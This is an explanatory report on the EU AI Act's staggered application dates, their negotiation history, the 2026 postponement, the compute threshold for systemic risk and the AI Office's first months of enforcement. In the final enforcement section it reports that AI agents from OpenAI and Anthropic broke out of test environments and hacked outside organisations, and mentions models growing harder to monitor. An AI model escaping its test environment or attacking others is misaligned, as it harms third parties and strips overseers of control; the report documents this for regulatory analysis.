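# The EU AI Act's application dates and forecasts of frontier AI capability

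## What does the AI Act require, and when does each part apply?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the final text in June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes the Act as essentially product safety law, which requires companies to make their AI safe before selling it and to do more when the risk is greater.

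Very little of this took effect when the Act entered into force. Legislators spread the starting dates over three years. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of those dates. The last of the main dates is now 2 August 2028.

### The groups of rules

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, the finished tools that people use, and sorts them by how much harm a given use could do. A smaller part deals with AI models, the trained components inside those tools. According to the European Commission, a model becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or model and puts it on the market. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

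Article 5 of the Act bans a few practices outright. These include social scoring, harmful manipulation and the bulk scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Employers also may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus added a ninth ban to the original eight, covering AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. "Nudification" apps are the obvious target, but the ban can also cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider has no reasonable safeguards against them.

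Providers may sell high-risk AI systems only after meeting a long list of conditions. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product safety laws that apply to it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, under eight sensitive areas that include employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists the EU product safety laws. AI is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery.

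In both cases the provider must manage risks, use good data, keep logs, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, gets a legal presumption that it complies. (Those standards came late, which was a main ground for the postponement of 2026.)

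The transparency rules require much less. Chatbots must let people know that they are dealing with a machine. Deepfakes need a visible label, and generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video must put machine-readable marks in their output. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has announced that its future models will watermark their text for this reason. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Most other systems, including spam filters and AI in video games, have almost no new requirements. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing its proposal put 85% of AI systems in this group.

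The 2021 draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models. Legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. OpenAI says it now publishes such summaries.

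Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", the legal term for large-scale harm that can spread through the many products and people relying on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models. Providers must evaluate these models, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. For example, a company whose new model can break into other people's computers must assess how serious that ability is and limit the danger.

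One product can fall under several of these groups. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment chatbot on a large company's model with systemic risk. The large company is responsible for the duties that apply to the model. The small firm is responsible for the transparency duties and, because the chatbot screens job applicants, the high-risk duties too. These three sets of duties start on different dates, so the AI Act begins to apply to the chatbot in stages spread over more than two years.

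### Entry into force, application and enforcement

Even a single duty can have three dates. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks shows how this works.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duty became part of EU law then but did not yet bind anyone, so providers could read it and prepare.

From 2 August 2025, a provider that released a new model with systemic risk and did nothing about that risk was breaking the law, but the Commission could not punish it for another year.

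Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission describes the year before it had these powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their safety practices. Most of the relevant providers had signed a voluntary code of practice and were implementing it.

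The Office still prefers these dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough, so the enforcement date changes less in practice than the legal text suggests. Axios reported that by the end of August 2026 the Office had not pursued any company for misconduct. The date still matters because a company has more reason to cooperate in a dialogue when the Office can fine it.

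The prohibitions had a longer gap between application and enforcement, at eighteen months. The original eight have applied since 2 February 2025, but the Commission dates the start of their enforcement to 2 August 2026. A ban can still have some effect before regulators enforce it. The Act's preamble mentions civil law, where a court could take the ban into account.

The Act has separate rules for AI that is already on the market when a duty starts to apply. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly, and the EU's amending regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A CV-sorting program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore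 stay on sale unchanged for years without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Postponing the high-risk rules delays protection and increases the number of systems that may never have to comply.

### The original and the present dates

Article 113 of the Act contains most of the application dates. The original dates below come from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the unamended text. The current dates come from the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rows on models and systems already on the market are based on separate transitional rules.

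| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibition of AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
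| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

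Nearly all of the delay is in the high-risk rules, with sixteen months for the uses in Annex III and twelve for the products in Annex I. Short summaries sometimes give 2 August 2026 as the original date for both, but the original date for Annex I was 2 August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the wrong date for Annex I in its opening and the correct one later.

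The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. It instead requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028.

The EU kept every date for the general-purpose model rules, which deal most directly with the most capable models. It postponed a set of rules that cover particular uses and products, whatever kind of AI is involved. As of early December 2026, the high-risk rules are the only main group that has yet to apply.

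### Deadlines and capability forecasts

A capability forecast estimates when AI will be able to do a specified thing. It can be a single date, but a forecast that gives a probability is more useful. A hypothetical forecast might give a 50% chance of AI doing all the work of a professional software engineer by the end of 2030. People with "short timelines" think that AI able to do most or all expert cognitive work is likely within a few years.

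Legislators set a legal deadline, and it stands until they change it. Annex III systems had a deadline of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, and moved it. Unlike a deadline, a forecast is a belief about the world that can turn out to be false, and a sensible forecaster changes it as evidence comes in. A deadline can still be a bad choice if it comes too early for companies to comply or too late to prevent the harm.

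Forecasts spread probability over many years, while a deadline is a single date. To take invented numbers, a forecaster who gives a capability a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 might also give it a 15% chance by the end of 2027. A rule starting in December 2027 would then probably apply before the capability arrives, with about a one in seven chance that it would not. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to have the capability without the rule.

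A forecast is useful only if the forecaster has defined the milestone. "Human-level AI" could mean a model that passes professional exams, a system that does a month of office work without help, or one that takes over the research of an AI company, and these might arrive years apart. Forecasters may therefore give the same date while expecting very different things, or give dates ten years apart simply because they have different milestones in mind.

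A forecast of what a laboratory will have is a poor match for the date on which rules about market products begin, because a company can have a model well before it sells access to it, and customers may take much longer to put it to use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release. But even before release, providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

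The milestone should also be relevant to the rule. CV-sorting software can treat an applicant unfairly even if it is far below expert level, so a forecast of expert-level AI is of little use in judging when applicants need protection from it. Such forecasts are more relevant to the duties on cyber offence and loss of control, because the need for those duties depends on what the models can do. Capability also has some bearing on the high-risk rules, since employers and public authorities will probably hand over more decisions to AI as it becomes more capable, which would give those rules more to cover.

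The people who set these dates, first in the negotiations of 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026, may not have considered the arrival of such capabilities. That may not matter much, since a duty that already applies also covers new and more capable models as they reach the market. But sixteen months could be a long delay in AI, and if short timelines are right, some of the most important changes could come before the last of the rules apply.

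## How were the original dates chosen?

EU legislators argued about how long after the AI Act's entry into force each rule should apply, rather than about calendar dates. They would agree on 24 months, for example, but until July 2024 nobody knew exactly when the Act would enter into force. Each original date therefore depended on both the agreed period and how long the EU institutions took to finish the law.

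Under the EU's usual procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from all three then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, the Commission and the Parliament wanted a general period of 24 months before the Act applied, and the Council wanted 36.

### The Commission's 24 months

Under the Commission's draft of April 2021, the Act would have applied 24 months after it entered into force, with two exceptions. The rules on national authorities and on the bodies that assess products would have applied after three months, and the rules on penalties after twelve. The prohibitions had no earlier date, so practices that the Commission considered unacceptable would have stayed legal under the Act for the full two years.

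The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff study that accompanied the proposal, comes closest to explaining the 24 months. The high-risk requirements are general, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission assumed that a large set of these standards could be ready "within 3-4 years from now", and expected this to coincide with the time needed to adopt the law plus the transitional period.

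Three to four years after April 2021 is April 2024 to April 2025. If the transitional period was to be 24 months, the Commission must have expected the Act to enter into force between about April 2022 and April 2023.

The Commission relied on a forecast of how fast legislators and standards bodies would work, and the forecast was too optimistic about both. The Act took more than three years to enter into force, which gave the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, more time than the Commission had assumed. They still missed a deadline of August 2025, according to the Commission, which had amended its request to them only in June 2025 to match the final text of the Act. The extra time probably helped less than it might have because the law was still changing while they worked.

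For AI in regulated products, the 2021 study mentioned "an appropriate transitional period" without specifying its length. The Commission wanted to fit the new AI requirements into the safety assessments that these products already undergo. The draft law gave them the same 24 months as everything else, but legislators later treated them differently.

### The Council's 36 months

National governments negotiate in the Council under a presidency that changes every six months. Slovenia drafted the first changes to the AI Act in late 2021, and France took over in January 2022. In a note on the closing articles dated 3 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), the French Presidency proposed extending the period before the Act would apply from the Commission's 24 months to 36.

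The Presidency explained the change in a single sentence of the note. It wanted to give member states more time to prepare for effective implementation, and companies more time to adapt, since the Act would have major consequences for them. It added that it was following the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

That comparison is odd, because the GDPR gave companies the same two years to prepare that the Commission had proposed for AI. It entered into force in May 2016 and applied from May 2018. The Presidency may have meant that two years had proved too short for the GDPR, or simply that a large regulation needs a long preparation period. In either case it was arguing from experience with an earlier law, and the note contains nothing about what AI might be able to do by the end of the 36 months.

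The Presidency also extended the period for national authorities and assessment bodies from three months to twelve, because several member states worried about governance. Each government had to choose and staff its authorities before anyone could enforce the law, and three months was very little time for that.

An extra year would have exempted more high-risk systems from the rules, a drawback the note does not discuss. The draft already exempted high-risk systems sold before the application date, and the French Presidency left that exemption unchanged.

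The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. *EU AI Policy and Regulation*, a blog post on the law firm site Inside Privacy, reports that the position kept the 36 months and added rules for "general purpose AI systems". The Commission would first study which high-risk requirements should apply to these systems, then write those requirements into an implementing act, a detailed measure that it can adopt without a new law. These rules would come into force 18 months after the AI Act was adopted.

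### The Parliament's position

The Parliament voted on its amendments to the Commission's draft on 14 June 2023. According to the European Parliament, 499 members voted for them, 28 voted against and 93 abstained. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), contains more than 700 amendments. They change every paragraph of Article 84, on reviews of the law, but leave Article 85, which contained the application periods, unchanged. The Parliament's position was therefore the Commission's 24 months. The text gives no reason for this, since there was no change to explain.

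The Parliament focused more on systems already in use. Its amendments would have required high-risk systems for public authorities to comply within two years of the Act's entry into force, even if they were on the market before the rules applied. Older AI in the EU's own large IT systems would have had four years. The Commission had wanted to exempt those IT systems unless a change in the underlying laws led to a significant change in the AI.

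### The compromise of December 2023

The Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* reports the announcement that the Act "should apply from 2026". The deal set several different application periods, which the table compares with the earlier positions. All periods are counted in months from entry into force, except the Council's 18 months, which ran from adoption.

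| Rules | Commission, April 2021 | Council texts, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | 24 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| National authorities and assessment bodies | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| General-purpose AI | No rules | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 24 | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 24 | 36 | 24 | 36 |

The negotiators gave high-risk uses the period that the Commission and the Parliament wanted and products the Council's 36 months, rather than choosing a period in between for both. They gave national authorities the twelve months from the French note.

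The final periods for the prohibitions and the rules on general-purpose models are shorter than either side had asked for. According to the Act's preamble, the prohibitions start early because the risks are unacceptable, and the model rules start early because general-purpose models are advancing and spreading rapidly.

The preamble gives no similar explanation for why products got an extra year. The most likely reason is that manufacturers and their assessors would have to fit the AI requirements into their existing safety procedures, a point from the 2021 study.

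Some of the periods also make sense as a work schedule. In a 2024 timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum, codes of practice for general-purpose models are due nine months after entry into force, three months before the duties for those models apply. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were due at 18 months, six months before the first high-risk duties. In November 2023, before the deal, the Commission also put out a call for companies interested in committing to follow the Act early.

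The Omnibus has since extended the high-risk periods to 40 months for listed uses and 48 months for products. Both are longer than the 36 months that the Council, the most cautious of the three institutions in 2022, had asked for.

### How the periods became dates

The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Under Article 113, it entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, 1 August 2024 (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The other original dates follow from that one. The prohibitions were due to apply after six months, on 2 February 2025. The rules on general-purpose models and national authorities, and most of those on penalties, were due to apply after 12 months, on 2 August 2025. The general application date was set at 24 months, 2 August 2026, and the date for AI in regulated products at 36 months, 2 August 2027.

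Periods counted strictly from 1 August would end on the first of the month. The legislators instead put calendar dates in the final text, each on the second of the month, so the periods no longer had any legal role.

Nobody renegotiated the periods in the seven months between the political deal and publication. National ambassadors and two parliamentary committees approved the text in February 2024, the full Parliament voted on 13 March, and lawyers and translators then checked it. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the EU's official record of the procedure, dates the Council's final approval to 21 May and the signature to 13 June. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum still expected the Act to enter into force in May or June and the prohibitions to apply in December 2024. The last formalities took about two months longer than that, so every date moved back too.

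The three years of negotiation affected the general application date more than the outcome of the disagreement over the general period, on which the Council and the Parliament differed by only twelve months. If the Act had entered into force when the Commission seems to have expected, the same 24-month period would have ended between April 2024 and April 2025, 16 to 28 months before the actual date. This delay arose because the period began only once the law was finished, not because the institutions decided on it.

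If the Act had entered into force by the end of 2022, it would probably have had no chapter on models such as those behind ChatGPT. The long negotiation delayed protection for job applicants and others whom the 2021 draft already covered, but it gave legislators time to write rules for a technology that had barely reached the public when they started.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have affected a text that governments had been working on since 2021. The Council's 18-month plan for general-purpose AI therefore came before the public excitement about these models, although it left the requirements for later.

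The Parliament voted three months after the release of GPT-4. Its text added duties for "foundation models", its term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Mondaq's *A New Milestone for the Regulation of AI Systems*, a legal commentary on the vote, attributes the Parliament's focus on generative AI to the technology's "recent and exponential development". But the Parliament left the Act's timing unchanged, so the new duties would have started after the same 24 months as the rest of the law.

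In the trilogues, the period for general-purpose models became twelve months. This is the only period for which there is good evidence that AI progress influenced the choice, because the preamble gives the pace of progress as the reason. Even so, the model rules did not begin to apply until 32 months after the release of ChatGPT.

Both high-risk periods were proposed before ChatGPT was released. The 24 months for listed uses came from the draft of April 2021, and the 36 months for products came from the French note of May 2022. Negotiators chose between the two after GPT-4 came out, so the new models could have made negotiators less willing to give employers and banks a third year. But if they thought the new models made the high-risk rules more urgent, they could have chosen a shorter period, as they did for the prohibitions and the general-purpose models.

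### Capability forecasts in the negotiating documents

The Commission used its 2021 impact assessment to justify the whole law, but the forecasts in it are about economics and adoption rather than AI capability. One was that global revenue from AI would pass $300 billion by 2024. Another, from the McKinsey Global Institute, was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to global economic growth until 2030. Based on a business survey, the Commission also thought it likely that more than half of EU businesses would be using AI within two years.

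The Commission cited projections that the EU AI market would be worth between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025, but warned that they could be too optimistic if AI remained unregulated and the public turned against it. Its example was facial recognition. In March 2020 a forecaster predicted that the market for it would grow 14.5% a year, but by June IBM had stopped selling the technology after claims that it was discriminatory.

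In the study's section on how the problem would evolve, the Commission expected companies to publish more ethical principles and AI to spread into more sectors, affecting a growing share of people's lives. A forecast of what AI could do would fit well in this section, but neither it nor the study's account of the technology gives a year by which AI would be able to do anything in particular. According to a footnote in that account, most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning that they followed instructions written by programmers instead of learning from data.

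The French note has no capability forecast, and neither do the Parliament's amendments on review and on systems already in use. The preamble justifies the early model rules by the speed of progress that legislators could already see, also without a forecast. Recent progress is evidence about the future, and a legislator who mentions it may well expect more, but it doesn't give a milestone or a year against which to check a deadline.

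All three institutions knew that AI was changing quickly. The Commission's draft calls it a "fast evolving family of technologies", and the Parliament changed "future technological developments" to "rapid" ones in another passage. They dealt with this mainly by making the law easier to update. The Commission would be able to add uses to the high-risk list, and the standards bodies would revise the technical standards as methods improved. The Commission also planned a group of experts to watch for new risks.

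The institutions disagreed about how often to review the Act. The Commission wanted to review the high-risk list every year. The French Presidency preferred every 24 months, while the Parliament kept the yearly review and extended it to the prohibitions. The Parliament also wanted the first full evaluation of the Act to take place two years after the rules began to apply, instead of three, and to cover the rules on foundation models.

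Reviews are a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about technology because they do not require anyone to predict it. They work less well if progress is very fast, because a list must still be updated after a review finds it out of date. Changing the main text requires another full legislative procedure, and the first one took more than three years.

Forecasts may have influenced the dates even though these documents do not mention them. Trilogues are private, and a negotiator's expectations about AI can affect a compromise without appearing in any official text. Forecasts of advanced AI were public throughout these years, and some of the people involved had probably read them. Negotiators may have given models twelve months because they believed much more powerful ones were coming soon.

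Forecasts probably played little role in the choice of the high-risk dates, however. The recorded reasons, which concern standards, national authorities and the time companies need to adapt, are enough to explain the periods. The drafts also had no calendar dates. Someone who expected a dangerous capability in 2026 and wanted the rules in place before then would have needed to know when the 24 or 36 months would start, and in 2022 nobody could predict that to within a year. Nobody could have compared the likely dates with a forecast until the last months of the legislative process, when the political deal was done and the periods were already agreed.

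## When do the rules for the most capable models take effect in practice?

In Recital 179, the legislators give their reason for starting the model rules early, which is the "rapid pace of technological advancements and adoption" of these models. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble, in which they explain the rules without creating new ones.

The recital supports only a fairly modest claim that progress in AI affected a date. The legislators named no milestone or year, so their reasoning would fit a period of six or nine months as well as the twelve they chose. They also mentioned adoption, and a model that spreads to millions of users can justify early rules without becoming any more capable. A recital is also a public justification for a compromise, so it may leave out what persuaded the negotiators in December 2023.

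It was also easier to set an early date for these rules than for the high-risk ones, because these rules did not depend on harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead, although following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. The Commission published the code in July 2025, after the 2 May target set in Recital 179, but the duties still began on 2 August.

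### Duties in 2025, enforcement in 2026

Providers' duties started before the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers over providers, and the article on fining them, apply only from that date.

Recital 179 gives no reason for this gap. If the pace of AI development justified binding companies in 2025, it presumably also justified supervising them that year. The most likely explanation is that the Commission needed time to staff a new office and write its procedures. It adopted the detailed rules for evaluating models and bringing proceedings on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before its powers began (Sorainen, *European legal update*, 2026). An earlier enforcement date might therefore have had little practical effect.

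Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The following example uses three hypothetical models that one company releases in the EU to show how the release date affects when the rules apply.

| Release | Duties bind from | Commission can enforce from |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| September 2025 | Release | 2 August 2026 |
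| September 2026 | Release | Release |

For the July 2025 model, the company has until August 2027, about two years after release, to publish a summary of the content used for training. For the September 2025 model, it has to publish the summary at release, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains. If it doesn't, it breaks the law from the first day, but the Commission cannot fine it for about eleven months. If the summary is still missing on 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand it and eventually impose a fine. For the September 2026 model, the company faces both the duty and a possible fine from the start.

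OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so the duties applied to it immediately. If OpenAI had released it a week earlier, it would have had until August 2027 to comply. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that critics were already questioning OpenAI's compliance by mid-September 2025, but the Commission could not yet open a formal case.

Companies also keep improving models after release, and it is not always clear when an improved version becomes a new model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its blog WSGR Data Advisor, advises providers to determine which of their models still benefit from the 2027 date and to document their reasoning.

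The training summaries give some idea of how well companies comply with a duty when nobody can enforce it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many laboratories had published only sketchy information, or none, by August 2026. That month the Commission sent formal copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they had either not published the summary or not answered informal questions about copyright. Some may have had only older models, and so more time to comply, but that is unlikely to explain every case. The enforcement date seems to have mattered, at least for this duty.

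The extra time for older models probably matters less for risks from the most capable models. The leading companies replace their best models every few months, so a model from July 2025 will be far behind by August 2027. Other companies' products could still be using it then, though, and people who have downloaded an open model can keep using it indefinitely.

### Which models count as the most capable?

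These dates apply to all general-purpose models, but the heavier duties apply only to those with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model can enter that class in two ways.

The first way a model can be classed as posing systemic risk is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

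The second is by designation. The Commission can place a model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It considers criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. This route is needed because a company with better training methods could build a very capable model with fewer than 10^25 operations, and the presumption would not cover it.

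The threshold came out of the final negotiations. The Parliament wanted a lower figure, which would have covered more models, and the Council wanted 10^26. Negotiators chose the number to pick out the few models that were at the frontier in 2023, and did not base it on a forecast of when models would become dangerous.

The legislators knew that a fixed threshold would get out of date. They wrote in Recital 179 that the AI Office should keep the classification rules current, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, though the Commission largely decides when that is. It can do so without reopening the whole law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

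By 2026 there was a good case that the threshold was outdated. In February the Commission listed a review of it among its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have changed the threshold, which is still 10^25.

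The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is now far below the frontier. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks was criticizing an American proposal that uses the same number, arguing that it would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. The same objection can be made to the EU's threshold.

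Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the class is for. If the class is meant to contain only models near the frontier, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold should rise as the frontier moves. If it is meant to contain every model that could, for example, help someone attack a power grid, there is a case for lowering the threshold, because such a model is no safer when a competitor has built a stronger one, and better training methods let companies reach the same ability with less computing.

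The outdated figure makes little difference to the most capable models, which are far above it. It affects less capable models that also exceed it, whose providers have to carry out the full risk assessments, and the AI Office, which has to supervise them all.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so member states' delays in naming national authorities have not affected these rules. The delays do affect the rest of the Act, which relies heavily on those authorities. Member states had to name them by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

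*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as escalating from requests for information to evaluations and then orders. The Office can begin an evaluation if the information is insufficient or if the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the source code. It can order a provider to act only after finding a breach or a serious risk.

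The Commission and a provider can settle a case before that point. During a dialogue with the Office, the provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Such commitments could quickly change how a laboratory works if they are specific enough for the Office to check.

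Christoph calculates that the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The EU sets higher maximum percentages in its data protection law (4%) and in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms (6%).

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these providers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some leading developers received no such questions because the Commission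 had already been in close contact with them.

If a provider does not reply to a request, the Commission can send another, and can then fine the company for not replying, even if the model itself breaks no rule.

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

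In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By late November it had asked for more. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

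On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a formal proceeding or a fine under the model rules.

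Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, three civil society groups and researchers including computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

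However, four months is a short time for a regulator. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office opens its first cases this winter and moves at a similar speed, the first fine for breaking the safety duties will probably not come before late 2027. By then the companies will have released several successors to the models that hacked other organisations.

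Slow cases can still change how companies behave. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The Commission also has a political reason to be careful. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay a very big price.

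### Staff and budget

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The regulation and compliance team, with 34 people, and the AI safety team, with 38, do most of the work described here. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for this work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two teams have 72 people. If all the new posts went to these teams, they would have 110, which is 50 short of Pour Demain's minimum. The shortfall may be larger, because the compliance team has other work besides supervising models. Voss wanted at least 200 people in the two teams, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the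 EU AI Office*.

Pour Demain's target is also set for 2030, more than three years after enforcement began. If AI advances as quickly as people with short timelines expect, the Office will have to deal with the most important models while it is still hiring.

Its workload is also growing. The Omnibus made the Office solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). That would include a company's own chatbot as well as the model behind it.

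Outside experts can make up for some of this. The scientific panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, is now the Office's chief scientific adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission also plans to pay for more outside capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, and its *AI Act* page gives 2027 as the expected start. For now, the Office can legally evaluate a frontier model but has limited means to do so, and it relies heavily on what the companies tell it.

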